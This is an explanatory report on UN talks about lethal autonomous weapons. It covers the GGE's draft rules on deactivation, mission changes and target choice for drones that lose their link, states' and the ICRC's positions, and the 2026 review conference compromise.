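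The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, contained measures that bear on lost links. Under this draft, States should limit which types of target a weapon can engage by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. They should ensure that people can deactivate it in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. It should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.

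Because the draft said "and/or", a state could comply without any means of recalling a drone, as long as the drone shut down by itself. That would suit a drone that has lost contact behind a ridge, but the draft set no maximum duration, and because it said "should", it created no duty. A stricter paragraph prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

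Cooperating drones often replan without their operator, which raises the question of whether the rule about changing missions allows it. Just before the group adopted its report, Türkiye said it understood the corresponding paragraph to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had already authorised. On that reading, D and E could divide up a search area, but they could not enlarge it or extend their own permission to strike.

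The definition could also cover many swarms that normally wait for approval. In the UN's automatic transcript of the same session, the chair explained that the test is the weapon's capability, regardless of what its designers intended. He distinguished a particular formation that the attackers have identified from a class of targets within which the system chooses. An operator who marks one convoy has chosen the targets, while one who allows strikes on any military truck in the valley leaves that choice to the drones.

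The group made further changes before adopting its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, so the December wording shows what was debated but may not match the agreed text. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting.

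At that meeting Russia said that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Austria replied that separate national interpretations would undermine the law. The standards already differ. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how long a drone may keep attacking without a link.

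Türkiye objected on different grounds, saying that the text created no new obligations, should not become the basis for a binding treaty and did not require constant direct human control. The ICRC's proposals focus on limits, predictability and the choice of targets, which people can settle before launch, so they do not depend on constant control either.

The ICRC asked for more than the group had agreed. In its August paper, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and noted that the draft no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. It doubted that weapons targeting people could spare wounded or surrendering soldiers. The problem is acute for a drone out of contact, because nobody can correct a mistake if a soldier surrenders after the link is lost. The ban would also stop a cut-off swarm from defending troops against attacking infantry.

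By August more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a new treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations before the existing treaty's review conference in November. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

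The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference president said in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that delegations chose the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in October, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can still block a binding protocol when the group reports in 2028.
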